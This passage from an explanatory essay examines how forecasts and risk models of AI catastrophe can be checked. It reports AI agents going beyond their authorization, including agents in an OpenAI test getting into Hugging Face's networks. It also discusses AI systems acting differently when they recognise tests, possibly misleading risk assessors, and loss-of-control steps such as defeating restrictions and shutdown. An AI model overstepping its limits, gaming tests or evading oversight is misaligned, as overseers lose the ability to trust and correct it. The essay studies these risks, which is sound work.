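Tan's challenges affect some parts of these forecasts more than others. METR's claim that horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 is about real AI systems, and other people can repeat the tests. The target of a forecast of next year's horizon on similar tasks doesn't exist yet, but METR can measure it next year if the tasks are long enough. Such a forecast might also be reliable, because the typical forecaster in the 2022 tournament did no better than a rule that trends would continue. The AI Futures Project suggests that a trend will last about as long as it already has, which for this one means roughly until the early 2030s.

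The step from a horizon to a superhuman coder has much less support. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, but an engineer's real work often has neither. Nobody has seen a system replace a company's programmers, so nobody can check what horizon that requires. Lifland's 80% range for the necessary horizon ran from one month to 1,200 years. That range spans about 14 doublings, so even if METR's trend continues exactly, at 4.5 months per doubling, the arrival date is uncertain by more than five years.

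Forecasts of what happens after that have the least support. The new model includes estimates of how quickly AI acquires research taste and how much harder new ideas become to find once AI does all the research. The group bases some of these on past data, such as how quickly AI systems have gone from below average to better than the best people at other tasks. But it calls many of the model's inputs intuitive guesses, and nobody has observed AI research without human researchers. Tan's reliability challenge therefore applies to these guesses even if they are right. Kokotajlo trusts the model less on this stage than on dates, and in December 2025 he expected little new evidence within a year.

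Forecasters could test the middle step sooner. Kokotajlo would like a careful study of how much faster programmers work with AI, repeated every six months. He thinks this would be a better trend to extend than time horizons because it measures the effect on real work, which forecasters now have to guess. If horizons kept doubling but programmers got no faster, forecasters would know that the model's link between the two was wrong and could change it before anyone built a superhuman coder.

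## Checking models of AI catastrophe

Researchers can't check a model of how AI could kill most of humanity against the outcome itself, because nobody should cause that outcome to test a model, and waiting for it would defeat the model's purpose. Waiting does work for less harmful events, such as the arrival of a superhuman coder predicted for 2031. Jackson and colleagues contrast AI catastrophe with floods, where modellers can check their figures against records of past floods.

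Models of AI catastrophe and models of nuclear war both have targets that cannot be observed, but evidence about AI is harder to get safely. People can count missiles and study smoke without making a war more likely. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) point out that even indirect evidence about AI typically requires building powerful AI, which adds to the danger if the danger is real. They therefore asked how much people could learn from theory.

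### Extinction-level Goodhart's Law

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, for example, an AI agent trained to score points learned to go round in circles collecting them instead of finishing the race. Kovarik and colleagues use the name "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law" for the hypothesis that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI agent pursued it to the extreme. They take no position on whether this is true, how much optimisation it would take, or whether anyone could build such an agent.

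They examine an argument for the hypothesis that has four steps:

1. People will specify goals imperfectly, because concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in physical terms.
2. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has an incentive to disrupt its surroundings, because it can use almost anything as a resource.
3. Extreme disruption would kill people, who depend on their bodies and their environment.
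4. Restrictions won't hold a sufficiently powerful agent. It could work through people, copy itself, disable the restrictions, or do something its designers hadn't foreseen.

Kovarik and colleagues use a rocket example to explain what a model of this argument needs. They imagine that Alice has built a rocket and aimed it straight at the Moon. Bob says it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A model that helps settle this must include the rocket's direction, the Moon's motion and the travel time, but it doesn't have to be accurate in every way. A model with a stationary Moon would predict a hit even if Bob were right, so it couldn't be used to test his objection.

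A model with all three features may still be inadequate. If it left out the Moon's size, for example, Alice and Bob couldn't work out how fast the rocket must go to hit the Moon. The Moon moves about 1 km per second and has a radius of about 1,700 km, so it takes nearly half an hour to move out of the path of a rocket aimed at its centre. The rocket would have to cover 384,000 km in that time, at more than 200 km per second.

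Each step of the argument about AI leads to a similar requirement.

| Step | What the model must include | Example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect goals | Concepts such as harm that aren't just built-in labels | An agent with two actions, "help" and "harm" |
| Disruption | Surroundings that the agent can alter or dismantle almost completely | A virtual conference centre full of fixed objects |
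| Extinction | An outcome that represents human extinction | Coast Runners, where the worst outcome is a crashed boat |
| Failed restrictions | At least one of the four ways round them | A model of the Earth built in the game Minecraft |

The modeller must also have tried to make the model at least roughly accurate. The rules of chess are a good model of the game, but not of a war between two medieval kingdoms.

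To prove anything with such a model, experts would have to find a nearly optimal strategy for each goal and prove that it is nearly optimal. They can do this for some forms of poker but not for the real world. Each requirement in the table makes the model more complex, so a model that meets them all may be too complex to solve. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to assess the risk of human extinction caused by AI, whether or not the risk is real. They give reasons to expect that every informative model is too hard to solve, but they haven't proved it.

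### Evidence without a proof

If Alice and Bob lived before calculus and couldn't work out the rocket's path, they could still time the Moon's motion and fire small rockets at moving targets. Kovarik and colleagues likewise accept that a model too complex for proofs could be useful for experiments, and that people might split the question into simpler parts and study them separately.

The boat in Coast Runners is already evidence for the first step, and researchers can test whether today's agents get round restrictions. But the hypothesis is about an agent with unlimited power, and every agent in an experiment has limits. Both believers and sceptics would expect a weak agent to stay within its restrictions, so seeing it do so would not help decide between them. Stronger agents would provide better evidence, but experiments with them would be more dangerous if the hypothesis is true.

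Tan also asks whether the target is possible. An agent that can optimise without limit may be no more possible than a frictionless plane. We could learn little about real AI systems from a proof about such an agent unless someone also showed how much optimisation is enough to cause extinction.

### Building a risk model from steps

People who want to quantify the risk of a catastrophe usually break it into causal steps, as Rasmussen's team did for reactor accidents. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into describing how a hazard could lead to harm, then estimating how likely and how severe each path is. It treats an AI system's score on a capability test as an input to this work, not as a measure of risk. A high score on hacking problems isn't enough to predict who would use the system, against whom, or how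 much damage they would do.

Jackson and colleagues describe a method that starts with historical data on attacks made without AI. Experts then estimate how an AI system with a given test score would change each number in the model, and a computer runs the model many times, drawing each value from its range. In one set of cyberattack models, AI can change the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success at each step, and the damage.

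Suppose 50 criminal groups each attempt four attacks a year. An attack has three steps, each with a 40% chance of success, and costs the victim $2 million if all three work. The expected damage per year is

$$50 \times 4 \times 0.4^3 \times \$2\text{ million} = \$25.6\text{ million}$$

If AI raises the chance of success at each step from 40% to 50%, the damage nearly doubles, to $50 million.

The result also depends on how the steps are related. Suppose the experts think each step's chance with AI is equally likely to be 20% or 80%. If the three chances vary independently, an attack succeeds 12.5% of the time on average. If they are all high or all low together, the average is

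$$\frac{0.2^3 + 0.8^3}{2} = 0.26$$

or about twice as much. A model with $n$ parameters has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs that could be related, which is 10 pairs for five parameters and 45 for ten. Estimating all these relationships adds more uncertain numbers, so Jackson and colleagues see a good practical case for models with few parameters. They also warn that the result may only be a lower bound on the risk, because modellers can include only some of the possible scenarios.

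Models of human extinction use the same sort of arithmetic. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways for humanity to survive: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, people ban it, its goals keep it from destroying humanity, or people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Humanity dies out or loses its autonomy only if all four fail. If each has an independent 50% chance of failing, the chance of disaster is about 6%.

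Cappelen and colleagues handle dependence by estimating each protection's chance of failing on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed. If the first has a 50% chance of failing and each of the other three then has a 70% chance, the chance that all four fail is about 17%. This is the right way to multiply, but the estimates are hard to make. For the last one, someone has to judge how well people would detect dangerous systems in a world nobody has observed, where AI is extremely powerful, no ban exists, and the systems' goals don't protect humanity.

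Even when people agree on the steps in a model, they can report very different headline figures. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, gives a best estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, and argues that averages mislead when the inputs are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Suppose the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% or 60%. It is probably below 3%, and the middle value is 1%, but the overall chance of a catastrophe is the average, 12.7%. A government that wants to know how often such a situation ends in disaster needs the average, even though most of it comes from one unlikely possibility.

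### Language models as experts

Few people know enough about both AI and, say, virology to supply the numbers for these models, so some modellers have asked language models to answer in place of experts. Jackson and colleagues cite work in which the language models' answers correlated strongly with those of human experts. They also cite a study that found language models were biased towards well-documented situations and inconsistent with one another. Other answers were coherent and plausible, but nobody has shown that they were accurate.

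Using AI systems to supply the estimates also risks circularity, because they resemble the systems being assessed. If the training data for both make AI seem harmless, the estimates will too. A more capable system might even give misleading answers when it recognises that people are assessing the risks of AI. Modellers could score language models on calibration questions, as Cooke did with people, but they would have to use questions whose answers became known only after the models were trained. Otherwise a good score might only show that the answers were in the training data.

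### A trial with 153 novices

The 22 experts at the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper didn't find a way to validate a whole model of an AI catastrophe, but they suggested testing parts of one with randomized trials. Trials will probably become more important, because incident reports often don't record what AI contributed and soon few attackers will work without it. A trial can still create a comparison group without access to AI.

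*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind. It tested whether language models help beginners do laboratory work similar to that needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use leading language models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet.

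Participants worked alone in up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received safety training and a list of goals, but no instructions for reaching them. The virus was harmless. The language models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The people judging the results didn't know which group a participant was in.

The main outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

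| Result | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Experts' and superforecasters' prediction for this | 27% | 12% |
| Completed the cell task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell task, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

A difference of one person on the main outcome could easily be due to chance. Because so few people succeeded, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in the trial, which included two simpler laboratory skills. They estimated that a participant with language models was 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with language models moderately reducing the chance of success, having no effect on it, or more than doubling it. They chose this analysis after seeing the low success rates,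 so it should count for less than a planned analysis.

People with language models did get further than the internet group. For 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, more of them reached the stage. They also finished the cell task about six days sooner. But the language models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

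The trial is good evidence against a risk model in which mid-2025 language models let most beginners do this work within eight weeks. It is also evidence about the accuracy of the experts who supply numbers for such models. Their predictions were too high for both groups, and they expected language models to more than double the success rate.

The trial by Hong and colleagues is weaker evidence against a modest benefit from language models. If the models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. Risk modellers also worry more about the most capable people than about the average participant. If a thousand people try to make a weapon, the danger depends on whether the most capable of them succeeds, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate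 the worst case. They didn't test whether anyone could obtain the materials, set up a laboratory or carry out the whole project.

A modeller also cannot simply apply the 1.42 to newer AI systems. Some of the obstacles participants faced could disappear quickly, and Hong and colleagues say that newer specialised systems already make far fewer errors with DNA sequences. Other obstacles, such as learning to handle cells without contaminating them, may last longer because people seem to learn these skills better by watching someone than by reading text. Participants might also have done better with more practice using AI, although those who used it more weren't more successful at the cell task. A trial with newer systems would show which of these obstacles remain.

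### Agents that acted without authorization

The biology trial tests a model of people misusing AI. In a loss-of-control model, the AI system itself does things that nobody authorized, and people can't stop it. Such a model might have five steps: an agent goes beyond its authorization, people fail to notice in time, the agent obtains computing power that its developer can't switch off, it defeats attempts to stop it, and it causes a catastrophe.

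In 2026 AI agents went beyond their authorization. In the best-known case, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test got into the networks of another AI company, Hugging Face. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026), no human knew of this or approved it, but the agents didn't copy themselves out of OpenAI's computers. Anthropic said of its own incidents that Claude had neither copied itself out nor deliberately tried to escape, in a statement quoted by Interos, a company that sells risk-management software.

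These incidents show that agents sometimes take the first step, and that people can fail to notice in time, at least for a while. They don't show whether an agent could take the remaining three steps, or how likely it would be to do so.

The incidents also fit other models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) offers one alternative in its title: a "normal accident" is the kind of failure that complicated, closely connected systems are bound to have occasionally. Suppose an analyst gives a 20% chance to a model in which AI will probably escape human control, and thinks that model made incidents like these 90% likely. If she thinks they were 60% likely otherwise, her probability for the model rises only to

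$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.8} \approx 0.27$$

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) listed warning signs in February, before the Hugging Face break-in in July. Their employer, the Institute for Security and Technology, later compared the year's incidents with this list in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. It is good that the list came before the break-in, but it would be better if outsiders judged whether the incidents match it.

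How people describe an incident can affect which model seems to have predicted it. A commentary published by the Belgian university VUB objects to accounts in which AI agents formed "civilisations" and sacrificed themselves for each other. The same record of what the agents did may sound like the start of a takeover if someone says they wanted freedom, but more like a badly designed test if someone says they kept working on a task after it had led them outside the permitted area.

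The number of incidents also means little without the number of opportunities. Three incidents in a thousand runs would be alarming, while three in ten million would suggest that the first step is rare. Developers know best how many runs there were, but workshop participants worried that developers would report successes more readily than failures.

### When a system recognises the test

Researchers can run their own tests instead of waiting for incidents, but an AI system may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Volkswagen once sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests. The test measurements were accurate but revealed little about how much the cars polluted on the road.

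Suppose researchers give a 20% chance that an AI system is dangerous, meaning that it would break its rules in 5% of runs when it doesn't recognise a test. A safe system never breaks them. After 100 independent runs without a violation, the chance that the system is dangerous falls to about 0.15%:

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.95^{100}}{0.2 \times 0.95^{100} + 0.8} \approx 0.0015$$

If a dangerous system recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those, it breaks its rules in only 0.5% of runs. The same clean record lowers the estimated chance that the system is dangerous only to 13%. If it recognises every test, the researchers learn nothing and should keep their estimate at 20%, however many runs they do.

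A violation during a test is harder to dismiss, but it can also mislead. An agent that recognises a test may treat it as a game and break rules it would follow in ordinary use. Researchers therefore need tests that closely resemble ordinary use, and evidence about whether the system can tell the two apart. Even then, a more capable successor may notice differences that the current system misses.

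### Are the probabilities good enough for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They don't object to such estimates in principle, or to people using them privately. But a government that restricts what people may do has to justify its decision to those people, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no sound basis for the numbers.

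There are no past AI extinctions from which to estimate the risk, as an insurer estimates a driver's risk from accidents involving similar drivers. There is also no reliable theory. People can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal adds that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low figure, but only for today's technology.

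Without data or a theory, forecasters have to guess, and their guesses differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster's estimate was 0.38%.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a track record can't reveal who is right about rare events. They imagine a perfect forecaster and another who is just as good except that she never gives a probability below 1%. If the two forecast different sets of events, and the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the number of forecasts needed to tell them apart is roughly

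$$\frac{1}{0.01^4} = 10^8 \quad \text{(logarithmic score)} \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{0.01^6} = 10^{12} \quad \text{(Brier score)}$$

These numbers are so large because luck affects the scores much more than a tiny difference in skill does. But if both forecasters answer the same questions, most of the luck affects them equally and cancels out. A rough calculation suggests that about 100,000 questions would then be enough, of which only the 1,000 or so about events with a chance below 1% would matter. That is still a lot of questions, and they would show skill only at forecasting rare events that people can score. The lack of comparable cases is therefore a better objection than the size of these numbers.

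Hickman (2024), who worked for the forecasting website Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for such events are useful and can help with policy. One reason to agree is that people who avoid numbers still judge risks. If one official calls the danger "small" and another calls it "serious", they may both mean 2%.

Imprecise estimates are also often good enough for making a decision. Suppose a safety rule would halve the yearly chance of a disaster that costs $10 trillion. If the rule costs $1 billion a year, it is worth having as long as that chance is above 0.02%, so someone who says 0.1% and someone who says 5% should both support it. If it costs $100 billion a year, the chance has to be above 2%, so they will disagree. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept much of this, because they want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates.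 Their argument is strongest against expensive restrictions that only the high estimates would justify.

But rejecting restrictions on AI development also requires a judgement about the future. Narayanan and Kapoor say that such restrictions would probably increase the risk of catastrophe, and they predict in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute) that people can keep control of AI without drastic policies. Nobody can check that prediction against the future either. They answer that people who want to limit others' freedom must meet a higher standard of evidence. That is a reasonable political principle, but it doesn't make low estimates of the risk more reliable.

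Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes reporting ignorance separately. For example, a die might have a star on one side, two blank sides, and three sides that you haven't seen. One side is known to have a star, so what Lohn calls the belief in rolling a star is 1/6. As many as four sides could have a star, so the plausibility is 4/6. Someone who judged only by the three visible sides would give a probability of 1/3.

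An expert who gives a 25% chance of catastrophe could mean that 25% of the evidence points to it and 75% against it, or that 0.1% points to it, 0.3% against it, and the rest is unknown. The ratio is the same in both cases, but a minister would want to know which she meant.

This would make disagreements clearer, but the new numbers are still guesses, and the result can depend heavily on how the analyst combines them. In Lohn's example, two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe and admit no ignorance. One standard rule gives a combined plausibility of 4%, and another gives 32%. Lohn accepts that this is an important shortcoming.

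### How far Tan's challenges apply

The surrogacy challenge applies least to models of misuse, because many of the things they describe already exist. Hong and colleagues could test a claim about beginners on real beginners. They can also answer the reliability challenge for that claim, because random assignment made it unlikely that the two groups differed much in ability at the start.

Loss-of-control models are harder to defend. Their first step is about agents that people can observe, but the later steps depend on AI systems that nobody has built yet. If someone says that a future system has a 30% chance of defeating every attempt to stop it, nobody can yet explain how they could have estimated it accurately.

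The human response in those later steps is easier to study, because the companies and officials who would have to respond already exist. The Institute for Security and Technology ran two exercises in 2025 about losing control of an AI system at a leading company, and concluded that monitoring and response lagged well behind what AI systems could do. A company could also hold unannounced drills to measure how long its staff take to notice an unauthorized agent and cut off its access. The results would replace one of the guesses in the model with a measurement, though they wouldn't show what a much more capable system would do.
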